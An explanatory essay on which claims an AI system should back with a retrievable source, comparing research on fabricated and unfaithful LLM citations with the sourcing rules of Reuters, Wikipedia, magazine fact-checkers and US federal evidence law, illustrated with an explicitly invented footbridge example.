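# Which claims should an AI refuse to assert without a retrievable source?

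## What does it mean for an AI to need a source before it asserts something?

Under a source requirement, a writer may assert certain kinds of claims only if they are supported by a document that readers can open and check. Wikipedia editors have enforced one since 2006 by tagging unsourced statements "citation needed", and newspapers and courts have their own versions. Whether such a rule should apply to artificial intelligence became a practical question with large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs write by predicting what text comes next, and they can produce a date, a sum of money or a quotation in the same tone whether it is accurate or invented.

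An invented detail presented as fact is a fabrication, and it can be hard to spot. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper about poetry workshops with two community groups. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, which Illingworth had co-written, was not a study of memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth admits that the error would have gone unnoticed in a summary of anybody else's paper.

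A source requirement applies to claims, and a claim is one statement that can be true or false by itself. Suppose that someone asks a model about the Orrevik footbridge and its engineer, Tove Askernes, and also wants to know what 15% of the cost would be. The bridge, the engineer and the answer are all invented:

> A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables. The Orrevik footbridge opened on 9 May 2009 and cost 4.2 million crowns. Tove Askernes took a bribe during its construction. Askernes later said of the bridge, "I would change nothing but the railings." Fifteen per cent of the cost is 630,000 crowns.

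The answer has five sentences but six claims, since the second sentence gives both the opening date and the cost. Lacking a source for the bribe is no reason for the model to withhold the remark about cables. "Refuse to assert" applies to one claim at a time, so the model removes or changes the accusation and keeps whatever doesn't depend on it.

### Memory and retrieval

A model can arrive at the opening date in two ways. One is model memory, meaning whatever it can state from training alone. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts the text of its training documents well. The weights hold associations rather than storing the documents as a library would. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which the model has combined "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single internal feature, and its weights connect that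 feature to "plays basketball". Recall in real models is messier. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces it through several intermediate steps and finds that, for a name such as Angela Merkel, more than one route through the model's layers is sufficient to reach the same fact.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, write that models are "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned, because standard training rewards them for predicting text and never for linking a fact to the document it came from. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, found that a model can answer accurately and still fail to cite the expected source. Without any lookup, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for accuracy on questions drawn from scientific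 papers, but 0.0 for citation precision, the share of its citations that named the expected paper. That scoring is strict, because another paper might have supported the same answer. Precision rose to 23.0 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, where a model can often guess an article's title from the subject. Training a small model on exercises that tied facts to titles raised its precision on the science questions from 2.4 to 32.6, but about two in three of its citations still didn't name the expected paper.

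Researchers also struggle to trace what a model knows to its source. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one training example had been missing. They picked facts that a small model learned from Wikipedia but failed to learn once they had removed the relevant sentences. Of the ten most influential sentences for a fact, only 19% mentioned both of the things it connects, such as Paris and France in "Paris is the capital of France", while 66% mentioned just one. Larger models may behave differently, but the result suggests that there may be no single document from which a model learned a given fact.

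A model will usually give a reference from memory even when it cannot look one up. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests without web search in which the rate of fabricated references ranged from 10.2% for the best model to 98.4% for the worst. The rate was 35.3% among the five models released in 2026, and only two of the 26 models ever declined to give a reference. Fabricated references can look plausible. In early tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), many paired real authors with titles that do not exist. The problem may be worse in newer models. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares open models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access and finds that the newer ones cite far more, including more fabricated references. The paper's conjecture is that developers now train models with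 search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

The other way to get the opening date is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. This helps with sourcing because a retrieved passage comes from a known location, while the origin of knowledge in the weights is "difficult to trace", as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) puts it. The ability to use supplied text is also separable from the ability to recall facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to suppress recall of facts about named things. They could answer almost nothing unaided, but they handled questions about supplied text as well as ordinary models did, and often better.

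An ordinary model can still draw on its memory when it is given a document. If the document overlaps with the training data, the model may write the same sentence from either source, and no one can tell from the sentence which one it used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measures how often a model answers from memory instead of from the passages it retrieved. The researchers took a fact that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it in the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. For the footbridge, they would change 2009 to, say, 1986 wherever it occurred. A model that still answered 2009 would be relying on memory. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory. The rate depends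 on which false fact is used. In one model, it fell from 8.2% to 4.6% when the false dates were only two to five years off. In the four models that reliably followed the citation format, 89% to 100% of the remembered claims still carried a citation. This is more troubling than the rate itself, because remembered claims were cited about as often as claims taken from the passages.

### True, sourced, supported, based on the source

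So a link after a claim proves less than it appears to. Four properties are involved, and the opening date can show how they differ. Suppose the footbridge did open on 9 May 2009.

If a model recalls the opening year correctly and cites nothing, its claim is true, but it is not sourced, based on a document or supported by one. If the model misremembers the year as 2007 and links to a tourist page that it never used and that gives no date, the claim is sourced only in the sense that it has a citation. It is false, and it is neither based on the page nor supported by it. Suppose instead that a local newspaper once misprinted the year as 2007, and the model misremembers the same year independently, then searches, finds the newspaper and cites it. The claim is now sourced and the newspaper supports it, but it is still false and not based on the newspaper. In a fourth case, the model reads in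 a council report that construction began in 2007, mistakes this for the opening year, and writes 2007 without a citation. That claim is based on the report, but it is false and unsourced, and the report does not support it.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Google researchers Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a passage P as supporting a claim s if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". They deliberately leave out whether P is right or reputable, so a misprinted newspaper can still support a claim. Their test also allows some reasoning. A passage that gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes, provided the reader can add and knows which films belong to it.

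It is harder to establish that an assertion is based on a source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful when the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it. The opposite is a citation that the model adds afterwards, choosing whatever document looks suitable. A small experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how superficial that choice can be. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there. Citations followed the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of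 cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These figures measure how easily planted words move a citation. They are not error rates for ordinary answers, because nobody plants such words in ordinary use.

Abbas and colleagues think it matters to a reader whether the model used the source it cites, even if the source supports the claim, because a passage that merely agrees with a claim adds no confirmation. That seems too strong for readers who open the link, since a council record of the opening date is good evidence however the model got the date. But the view is right about readers who don't open the link. For them, most of a citation's value depends on the assumption that the document constrained what the model wrote, which is false when the citation was attached afterwards.

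### Four tests of a retrievable source

A retrievable source is a document that readers can check for themselves. It must exist and open, and readers must be able to find the passage that supports the claim.

The minimum requirement is that the source exists, and models still sometimes fail to meet it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems with search had cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% led nowhere and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, so they had probably never existed. The archive has gaps, so the division between invented and dead addresses is approximate. That distinction doesn't matter for the second test, because a reader who gets an error page cannot check the cost of a footbridge in either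 case. Counting both kinds, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed to open.

The third test catches a citation that is technically honest but too broad to be useful. If the model cites the council's accounts for 2009 and they run to 300 pages, the 4.2 million crowns may well be in there, but the reader needs a page number or a few words to search for. Illingworth recommends having the model quote the exact sentence behind every number, then opening the source anyway, since the model can invent the sentence too.

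Most failures occur on the later tests. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) followed the links in research reports by 14 models. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Another language model judged the citations, after the researchers had calibrated it on 50 to 100 of its verdicts. It failed a citation if the page contradicted the claim, lacked the information or left the matter uncertain, so the figure combines the third and fourth tests. Even so, many pages on the right topic don't support the claim, and a hurried reader will miss this. Illingworth now sees this problem more often than invented sources, as when a real paper found a correlation and the summary reports a cause.

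A claim that passes all four tests can be checked, but it isn't necessarily true. The source may be wrong, and the model may not have relied on it.

### Triggers and responses

To demand a source for everything would bury the footbridge in links, starting with one for the cables. A workable rule needs triggers, features of a claim that bring the requirement into force. The usual candidates are:

- specific detail, where a vaguer statement would also have been true;
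- numbers and dates;
- named parties, that is, identifiable people or organisations;
- quotations;
- contested matters, on which the people involved or the experts disagree;
- high stakes, where a false claim could seriously harm the reader or the person it describes;
- facts that change, such as the footbridge's current weight limit.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, already uses a list of this kind. It instructs an automatic judge to require a citation for any sentence that introduces a concrete factual claim, an empirical result, a dataset or model detail, a number, a comparison or an attribution. Transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited are exempt. Read literally, "concrete factual claim" would also include the cables example, so most rules exempt common knowledge, meaning facts that are generally known and not in dispute.

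Without good triggers, an AI cites sources for the wrong claims. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long the character Gabby spends in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The answer cites three documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, and none for "three months", which is what the reader wanted to know.

Applied to the footbridge, the triggers fall like this:

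| Claim | Triggers |
|---|---|
| A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables | None; common knowledge |
| The footbridge opened on 9 May 2009 | Specific detail, date |
| It cost 4.2 million crowns | Specific detail, number |
| Askernes took a bribe | Named party, high stakes, contested if she denies it |
| Askernes said she would change nothing but the railings | Quotation, named party |
| Fifteen per cent of the cost is 630,000 crowns | Number, computed from the cost |

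Once a trigger applies, the model has five options. For the cost, it can assert the figure flatly, cite the council's accounts for it, or hedge ("probably about 4.2 million crowns"). It can also back off to a more general claim that it is more confident in ("several million crowns"), or abstain and leave the cost out, with or without saying why. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tests a prompt that uses the last two options by having the model reread its own answer and either remove each claim it is unsure of or make it less specific.

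Unlike that prompt, a source requirement does not depend on the model's confidence. A model may be highly confident in the date 9 May 2009, and be right, but have no source for it. Under a strict rule it must then withhold a true statement. That is a real drawback, but it means the reader does not have to take the model's confidence on trust.

The 630,000 crowns figure needs whatever source the bridge's cost needs, because it is calculated from that cost. No document has to contain the figure itself, since anyone can multiply 4.2 million by 0.15. But if the bridge cost 4.6 million, the right answer is 690,000, and the model is wrong even though it multiplied correctly. If the model withholds the cost, it has to withhold the 630,000 too.

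## Which statements do newsrooms and encyclopedias require to be sourced?

One of the strictest written sourcing rules comes from the news agency Reuters. An edition of its handbook archived in 2011 required journalists to source "every statement in every story" except established facts, information clearly in the public domain (such as court documents), and anything a Reuters reporter, photographer or camera operator had witnessed.

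Reuters required a source for every statement unless an exception covered it, whereas *DEEPRUBRIC* lists triggers for requiring one. A reporter writing about the Orrevik footbridge would have had to give a source for the figure of 4.2 million crowns, unless it was on the public record. The reporter could have described the opening ceremony without a source if they had attended it.

### Disputes, quotations and the ranking of sources

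The Reuters rule was stricter for contentious statements. Reporters could open a story about an uncontentious event with an unsourced paragraph if they gave the source soon afterwards. If the opening made a contentious statement, they had to source it immediately and again every time they repeated it.

Reporters also had to name the accuser before the accusation. In the handbook's example, the reporter writes that the Gallic leader Vercingetorix accused Julius Caesar of genocide, rather than writing that Caesar committed genocide and adding "Vercingetorix said" at the end, where a hurried reader might miss it. For the footbridge, the reporter would write "A former contractor accused Askernes of taking a bribe". The contractor would also have had to speak on the record, because Reuters let anonymous sources make allegations only in the rare case of a senior official giving a considered statement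 of policy. When quoting someone, reporters had to identify the speaker quickly, usually after the first sentence.

The handbook also ranked sources. A Reuters journalist or camera at the scene came first, followed by a source whom the reporter could name, with the person's position. Unnamed sources came last. Among them, a foreign minister talking about foreign policy ranked above a company spokesman, who ranked above "diplomatic sources". Reuters preferred named sources partly because a name gives the agency more protection if someone challenges the story and makes it harder for the source to deny having spoken. The handbook concedes that a named source may be no more reliable than an unnamed one.

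A newspaper can also attribute a claim without giving readers a retrievable source, as it does when the source is anonymous. If Reuters cites "a source familiar with the council's accounts", readers learn roughly how close the informant was to the facts, but they have to rely on Reuters, which accepts sole responsibility for what its anonymous sources tell it. A model that wrote the same phrase would have no comparable way to earn readers' trust.

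The agency's exceptions don't transfer well to a model either. A model did not witness the opening of the footbridge. The closest it comes to witnessing something is carrying out a step in front of the reader that the reader can repeat, such as working out 15% of the cost. The public-domain exception would weaken the rule more. It makes sense for a reporter who has just read the court document, but a model answering from memory could apply it to almost any claim, since so much of its training text was public. The remaining exception, for established facts, closely resembles one at Wikipedia.

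Under the 2011 handbook, reporters were not to write "it was not known who committed the robbery", because this usually means only that the reporter doesn't know. They were to write that the police said they did not know. AI models should follow the same rule. "No record of the bridge's cost survives" also needs a source, and a model that has only failed to find a record doesn't have one.

Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the agency's page of general principles, still contained much of this in May 2024. Journalists must prefer named sources in most circumstances, name the source of any opinion they quote, and credit material they did not gather themselves, even when it comes from a rival agency. The page does not repeat the every-statement rule, which in 2011 was in a separate chapter on sourcing. Journalists may cut a redundant word or clause from a quotation if the meaning stays the same,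 and may sometimes correct a slip of grammar, but may not reword a phrase.

The page also warns against translating a quotation back into the speaker's own language. If a French politician talks to an American newspaper, a French version translated from the printed English will almost certainly differ from what the politician said. Reuters recommends reported speech in such cases. A model could back off in the same way. If it has a source for the gist of what Askernes said about the railings but not for her exact words, it can report the gist without quotation marks.

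### Checking a fact and showing its source

Magazines have a different tradition, in which a second person checks the writer's facts before publication. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the practice began in 1923 with *Time*, whose founders set up a research department so that every printed word would be objectively verifiable. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2020 that checkers at *The New Yorker* go through every word, including the poems, fiction and captions. At *The Atlantic*, according to *Word by Word, Line by Line* (Rolzhausen, 2023), checkers verify everything from quotations to broad generalities. This takes a few hours for a very short article and can take months for a complex, legally risky one.

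This kind of checking has no exemption for common knowledge. *Fact-checking 101*, a checklist for reporters from the Association of Health Care Journalists, includes even "things you think you know are true". A checker at such a magazine would look up the cables. Most newsrooms can't afford this. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, notes that reporters more commonly check their own stories and the legal department has the final say.

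Writers attach footnotes to their drafts with links and other leads for the fact-checker to follow, but the checking is often invisible in print (Nieman Storyboard, 2025). The Open Notebook's *Sample Annotation for Fact-Checking* shows such a draft. Direct quotations are marked with their time in the recording. Statements that are unattributed in the published story still have notes identifying the interviews behind them, and facts the writer knows from experience have notes too.

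Checking a fact and showing the reader its source are separate duties, and a publisher can perform either without the other. A magazine might confirm an opening date with the council and print it without a source. A model might attach a link to the date without checking that the linked page supports it. Reuters expected its reporters to do both. They had to check even what a named source told them, and they remained responsible for the accuracy of any report they quoted from another outlet.

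British broadcasting standards lean towards the duty to check. *Broadcast Code Section 5*, from the media regulator Ofcom, requires broadcasters to report news with "due accuracy" and present it with due impartiality. Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reported that the BBC's revised editorial guidelines, in effect from 1 September 2025, put impartiality before accuracy. Taken by themselves, accuracy and impartiality are standards for the finished programme, so a bulletin could meet both without telling viewers where each fact came from.

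An AI rule should copy the duty to show sources. Readers of *The Atlantic* can't see its fact-checking either, but they know that a magazine with a reputation and a legal department stands behind it. Reuters also holds individuals responsible. When it adopted AI tools, its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, told staff that "if your name is on a story, you are responsible" for its meeting the agency's standards (The Baron, 2023). Nobody's name is on a chatbot's answer, and usually no editor sees it before the reader does. If the developer says that the model checks its facts internally, the reader can't tell whether it did so for this answer. If the answer links to the council's accounts, the reader can at least check whether they support it.

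This choice moves the work of checking from the publisher to the reader, who may not do it. The model still has to check its sources, even though an outsider can enforce only the duty to show them. A model that shows sources without reading them will produce more of the unsupported citations that Onweller and colleagues found.

Magazine writers annotate the drafts they give to fact-checkers, citing a specific place in a source for each fact and saying when they themselves are the only source. A chatbot should annotate its answers in a similar way, because its readers have to do the checking. But magazine checkers want a note on every fact, and few readers would tolerate that in an ordinary answer.

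### Wikipedia's two requirements

Wikipedia has the same problem, since its readers also see the notes. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, deals with it by having a broad requirement and a narrow one. The broad one is that a reliable published source must exist for everything in an article, whether or not the article cites it. An editor who is certain that the footbridge opened on 9 May 2009 still can't add the date if nobody has published it. The narrow one is that some material must carry an inline citation, a note attached to the passage it supports. This applies to:

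- quotations;
- material that someone has challenged;
- material that someone is likely to challenge;
- contentious matter about living or recently deceased people, which has stricter rules of its own.

Apart from quotations, the list covers only claims that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, so numbers, dates and other specific details don't automatically need a source. That suits an encyclopedia that anyone can edit. If an editor wrongly assumes that nobody will question the cost of the bridge, someone else can question it a week later, and a citation then becomes compulsory. A model's answer reaches the reader without that second check, so the model has to predict the challenge. The readers best able to challenge a claim about the bridge already know something about it, which makes them the least likely to have asked.

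Under Wikipedia's policy, the burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores the material. Once that editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the material must say what is wrong with it. The source must contain the information explicitly, and editors should ideally give a page number. They may not combine sources to reach a new conclusion. Suppose one newspaper reports that Askernes chose the building contractor and another reports that the contractor paid for her holiday. An editor can't cite the two together for the claim that she took a bribe. Rashkin and colleagues' test allows more reasoning, including simple addition. Wikipedia's standard seems right for accusations, because the accused person would dispute the reasoning itself, but needlessly strict for sums.

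Surprising claims need more than one high-quality source, so in effect, less likely claims require more evidence. Wikipedia's verifiability policy lists some warning signs, such as a claim that contradicts the prevailing view in a field, or a reported remark that seems out of character for the speaker.

Wikipedia's rules on access, though, are looser than a requirement that sources be retrievable. Editors may cite books held only by libraries, paywalled articles, documents in public archives and even tombstone inscriptions. If one editor can't access a source, another may be able to check it for them. An article has many readers, and when one of them checks a source, the others benefit. A chatbot's answer may have only one reader, so a citation to a distant archive is much less useful there.

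Wikipedia's editors may delete material that lacks a required citation or tag it "citation needed". In a 2006 message that the policy still quotes, co-founder Jimmy Wales complained of editors tagging things they had merely "heard somewhere" and wanted such material removed "aggressively" unless someone could source it. Editors still leave many statements tagged. Wikipedia's page on "citation needed" counted 520,608 articles with statements awaiting verification in a copy stored in May 2024. Readers can at least see from the tag that a statement lacks a source, but they get no such warning when a model asserts an unsourced figure without qualification.

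### The common-knowledge exemption

Wikipedia's essay *Must I add a citation?*, which is advice from contributors and not policy, says a statement needs no citation if it is not a quotation, not extraordinary, not disputed or likely to be, and not negative about a living person. The essay adds that "general or subject-specific common knowledge" often needs no citation. Nor does the plot of a novel in an article about that novel, because the book is the obvious source.

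Common knowledge is harder to define when it is specific to a subject. Harvard's *The Exception*, a guide for students, gives the example that culture is a means by which humans adapt to their environments. Almost all anthropologists hold this, so a student can write it without a source, though most other people have never heard it. A better test than whether the reader already knows a fact is whether it is undisputed and any general reference work would confirm it. If the test depended on the reader, a model would have to cite a source for how a suspension bridge works when a child asks but not when an engineer does, even though the child could look it up in an encyclopedia.

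Harvard also tells students to cite the source if they aren't sure that a view is the consensus. According to its guide, opinions and interpretations become common knowledge less easily than historical or scientific facts, and someone else's exact words hardly ever do. Citing when unsure is a sensible default for a model too, but it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. A model that misremembers a bridge's opening year with complete confidence will also be confident that the year is common knowledge. The exemption for common knowledge therefore has to depend on the kind of fact rather than the model's confidence, and would cover facts such as how suspension bridges work.

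Wikipedia's editors have not settled which statements need a source. They have written one essay titled "You don't need to cite that the sky is blue" and another titled "You do need to cite that the sky is blue".

### What editors cite in practice

Written rules leave so much to judgement that it helps to look at what editors do. The best evidence is from *Citation Needed* (Redi, Morgan and colleagues, 2019), a study of which sentences on Wikipedia need a citation and why.

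The researchers began with the reasons that English Wikipedia editors had typed into more than 200,000 "citation needed" tags, and used software to sort these into groups. This didn't work, because editors had often used the field for other things, such as reporting a broken link. The researchers then started from the verifiability policies of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias, followed the links to related guidelines, and condensed them into 28 distinct rules. Finally, they removed the citations from sentences in Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors rate most highly, and asked 36 editors from the three Wikipedias to decide whether each sentence needed a citation and explain why in their own words.

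The result was a list of eight reasons to cite a source:

| Reason | What the sentence contains |
|---|---|
| Quotation | A direct quotation or close paraphrase |
| Statistics | Statistics or data |
| Controversial | A surprising or potentially controversial claim |
| Opinion | A person's subjective opinion or idea |
| Private life | Details such as a date of birth or relationship |
| Scientific | A technical or scientific claim |
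| Historical | A general or historical fact that is not common knowledge |
| Other | Anything else, which the editor then describes |

The list also has five reasons not to cite a source. The sentence may state common knowledge, describe the plot or a character of the work the article is about, repeat something the article has already sourced, or belong to the introduction and summarise what the article sources later. The fifth is again "other".

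To test the list, Redi and colleagues showed random sentences from Featured Articles to 35 English Wikipedia editors, who chose a reason from a menu. A software fault spoiled some of the 502 labels they collected. In the valid labels, editors marked 255 sentences as needing a citation and 80 as not needing one. They marked roughly 80% of the 255 because the sentence contained a historical fact, a direct quotation or a scientific fact. Few editors chose "other", which suggests that the list leaves out little that matters to them.

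Editors agree less about what makes a source necessary than the 80% figure suggests. "Historical" covers any general fact that isn't common knowledge, so an editor who picks it has said little more than that the common-knowledge exemption doesn't apply. "Controversial" is closest to the policy's test, which is whether someone is likely to challenge the material, but it shares the remaining 20% with statistics, opinion, private life and "other". Editors could choose only one reason, and may have thought a historical fact needed a source because someone might challenge it. Even so, they seem to have worked more like Reuters reporters than the policy suggests, asking for a source unless they saw a reason not to.

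Having to choose one reason also obscures how often numbers are a reason to require a source. The researchers gave 166 of the sentences to paid online workers with no special knowledge of Wikipedia, with three workers labeling each sentence. The workers agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, and their answers mostly matched the editors'. Where the two groups differed, the sentence often contained several kinds of claim. For example, an editor labeled a sentence about an act of Congress that forced the US Treasury to buy 4,500,000 troy ounces of silver a month as historical, while the workers labeled it as statistics, and both were right. This is a good reason to apply triggers to individual claims rather than whole sentences. The overlap may also explain why the paper's results list scientific facts among the three most common reasons, while its concluding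 discussion lists statistics instead.

### Teaching a machine to see the need

Redi and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict whether a sentence needs a citation. They took 20,000 sentences from Featured Articles, 10,000 with a citation and 10,000 from paragraphs that had none. They trained the network on half of the sentences and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Individual editors, judging sentences from the same kind of article, scored 0.77. They rarely missed a sentence that had a citation, but they asked for many more citations than the published articles contained.

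This doesn't mean that the network understands sourcing better than editors do. Answers were marked correct if they matched the published article, and a Featured Article is the product of long discussion among people who know its subject. An editor looking at one highlighted sentence in an unfamiliar article has neither that discussion nor that knowledge to draw on. The researchers suspect that such editors fall back on the general principle and ask for a source to be safe. An automatic judge that grades an AI's answers one sentence at a time is in much the same position, and may be just as likely to ask for too many sources.

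The network succeeded partly because of how the articles were laid out. In Featured Articles, the strongest single clue was whether a sentence stood in the introduction, where editors usually omit citations because the details follow later. Its correlation with the need for a citation was −0.62, while the best clue from wording, the presence of verbs such as "say" and "underline", reached only 0.11. A chatbot's answer often has no such introduction. When the researchers tried the network on sentences from televised British and American political debates, it tended to label all of them as needing no citation, although fact-checkers had marked many as worth checking. A developer could not simply use a classifier trained on Wikipedia to decide when a chatbot should cite.

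The network was also much worse at predicting why a sentence needs a citation. Retrained for this task, it scored about 0.6 for historical and scientific facts and 0.52 for quotations, but 0.20 for statistics and just 0.04 for controversial claims. The researchers had only around 4,000 labelled sentences, and far fewer for the rarer reasons. Language models are much more capable and would surely do better. But more data probably won't entirely fix the low score for controversial claims, because a sentence may not show that its claim is disputed. For example, a sentence about the bribe may not mention that Askernes denies taking it.

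Editors' habits are also an imperfect guide because a citation can reflect a dispute between editors as much as readers' need for a source. Redi and colleagues mention earlier research by Forte and others, who found that Wikipedia editors add citations mainly to protect information they expect someone to delete.

### The objection that sources clutter the text

Newsrooms and encyclopedias that require sources also discourage unnecessary ones. Reuters told its reporters not to attribute the obvious, and mocked the sentence "Destruction of half its army is a serious blow to Rome, military analysts said." It also told them to begin most stories with the news rather than the source, and not to repeat a source when it was already clear who was responsible for a statement. Wikipedia contributors warn each other against "over-citation". Wikipedia's page on why most sentences should be cited reports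 that its author proposed requiring a reference for every sentence, except for things like the colour of the sky, and that the community rejected the proposal more than once.

Clutter annoys readers and can make a missing citation harder to notice, as in the answer about *The Choice* that Wallat and colleagues describe.

Most of the clutter, though, comes from repetition and from sourcing the obvious, and an editor can cut both without touching the claims that matter. The source itself need not be long. Reuters asked for a source of one or two words in its news alerts, and gave the example "CAESAR STABBED - REUTERS WITNESS". Wikipedia's numbered notes take up even less space, and software can hide a chatbot's sources behind a small mark until the reader wants them.

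However, when a paragraph has only one reference, at the end, readers can't tell which sentences it covers, according to the rejected proposal. Wikipedia readers can search the article's history to see whether the same editor added the whole paragraph along with the reference, but a chatbot's answer has no such history. If the footbridge answer ended with a single link to the council's accounts, a reader might reasonably assume that the accounts supported the bribery accusation as well as the cost. One citation can cover the opening date and the cost if the same page gives both and the link comes directly after them. The accusation needs its own citation every time it appears, as at Reuters.

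## What do courts require behind a statement before they will hear it?

In a US federal trial, the Federal Rules of Evidence determine which statements a jury may hear. The opposing side can object to a statement, and the judge decides whether the jury may consider it, whereas Reuters left the sourcing of a story to its own reporters and editors.

Suppose that the council that paid for the Orrevik footbridge sues Tove Askernes in a federal court over the alleged bribe. Six rules would cover most of what its witnesses wanted to say:

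| Rule | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 602, personal knowledge | Ordinary witnesses may testify only to what they have perceived themselves | A guest at the opening may give its date |
| 802, hearsay | A party may not use a statement made outside the trial to prove that what it says is true, unless an exception applies | A clerk may not prove the bribe by saying "a contractor told me about it" |
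| 901, authentication | A party must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is | A colleague identifies Askernes's handwriting on a letter |
| 1002, the original | To prove what a document or recording says, a party must produce it, though a copy usually suffices | The council produces the letter instead of describing it |
| 201, judicial notice | A judge may accept a fact without evidence if nobody could reasonably dispute it | A suspension bridge hangs its deck from cables |
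| 702, expert opinion | The party calling an expert must show that the opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods | An engineer explains the calculation behind her view that the cables were too thin |

### Hearsay and its exceptions

Whether a statement is hearsay, under Rules 801 to 807, depends on what a party wants to prove with it. If the council calls the clerk only to show that rumours had reached the town hall by 2010, the contractor's remark isn't hearsay, because its truth doesn't matter. Askernes's own statements also aren't hearsay if the council uses them against her.

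Rule 803 allows some kinds of hearsay whether or not the original speaker could come to court. Public records are one kind, so the council's official accounts could prove the cost of the bridge unless Askernes showed they were untrustworthy. Passages from learned treatises are another, so a lawyer may read aloud from an engineering handbook once an expert has relied on it or been questioned about it, if someone establishes it as a reliable authority.

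Other exceptions, in Rule 804, apply only when the speaker is unavailable. If the contractor has died but once told a friend "I paid Askernes", the friend may be able to repeat this in court, because people seldom confess falsely to a crime. Under Rule 807, a court may admit other statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. When one statement reports another, Rule 805 requires an exception for each.

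Most of these exceptions depend on how a statement came about, such as through an official's duty to keep accounts, and none depends on how confident the witness is. A source requirement for AI could similarly prefer official accounts for the cost of a bridge and a handbook for its engineering. But it shouldn't copy the courts' list, which has no general exception for newspapers. If the council used a local paper's report of the opening ceremony to prove the date, the report would usually be hearsay. Wikipedia would accept the same report, and its approach is better for an AI's readers because they can open the report and judge it for themselves.

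### Matching the rules to an AI's claims

Rule 201 is the courts' version of the common-knowledge exemption. It covers facts that are generally known in the area the court serves, and facts that anyone can readily and accurately determine from sources whose accuracy nobody could reasonably question. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the rules, gives distances on Google Maps as an example in its minutes (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). A judge could not take notice of the footbridge's opening date just because she remembered it, since private knowledge isn't general knowledge. The same restriction suits a model that is confident of a date.

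Rule 1002 applies to a quotation only when it comes from a document or recording. A guest who heard Askernes say that she would change nothing but the railings may repeat the remark in court from memory, even if a journalist also recorded it. Someone who had only read the remark in a newspaper could not testify to what the newspaper printed, and the party offering the quotation would have to produce the article. Like that reader, a language model learns quotations from text, so a court-style rule would require the original for every quotation it gave.

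Under Rule 1004, courts accept other evidence of a document's contents if the original has been lost or destroyed, unless the party offering the evidence lost or destroyed it in bad faith. A model shouldn't get this exception, because it can't distinguish a lost original from one that never existed.

"X said" claims raise the hearsay problem. "A former contractor accused Askernes of taking a bribe" may be good evidence that the contractor made the accusation, but it is hearsay if used to prove the bribe. A judge can tell jurors to treat the statement only as evidence that the accusation was made. A model's reader gets no such instruction unless the model supplies it. Repeating an accusation can also be defamatory, even when the writer attributes it.

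Rule 702 applies to claims that take expertise to establish, such as that the cables were too thin. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion meets the rule's requirements. Authentication under Rule 901 is much easier, since the judge need only find that a reasonable jury could think the item genuine.

The Advisory Committee has considered whether authenticating evidence is too easy now that anyone can make a convincing fake recording with AI. Under its draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence for a court to find fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. The committee has not formally proposed the rule, partly because the problem seems rare in court. Of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge.

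At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that there could be other clues, such as the device a file came from. A reader who doubts a figure in a chatbot's answer has even less evidence, because a sentence carries no such traces. A model should therefore have to supply a source without a reader first having to show that something is wrong.

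### Where the comparison breaks down

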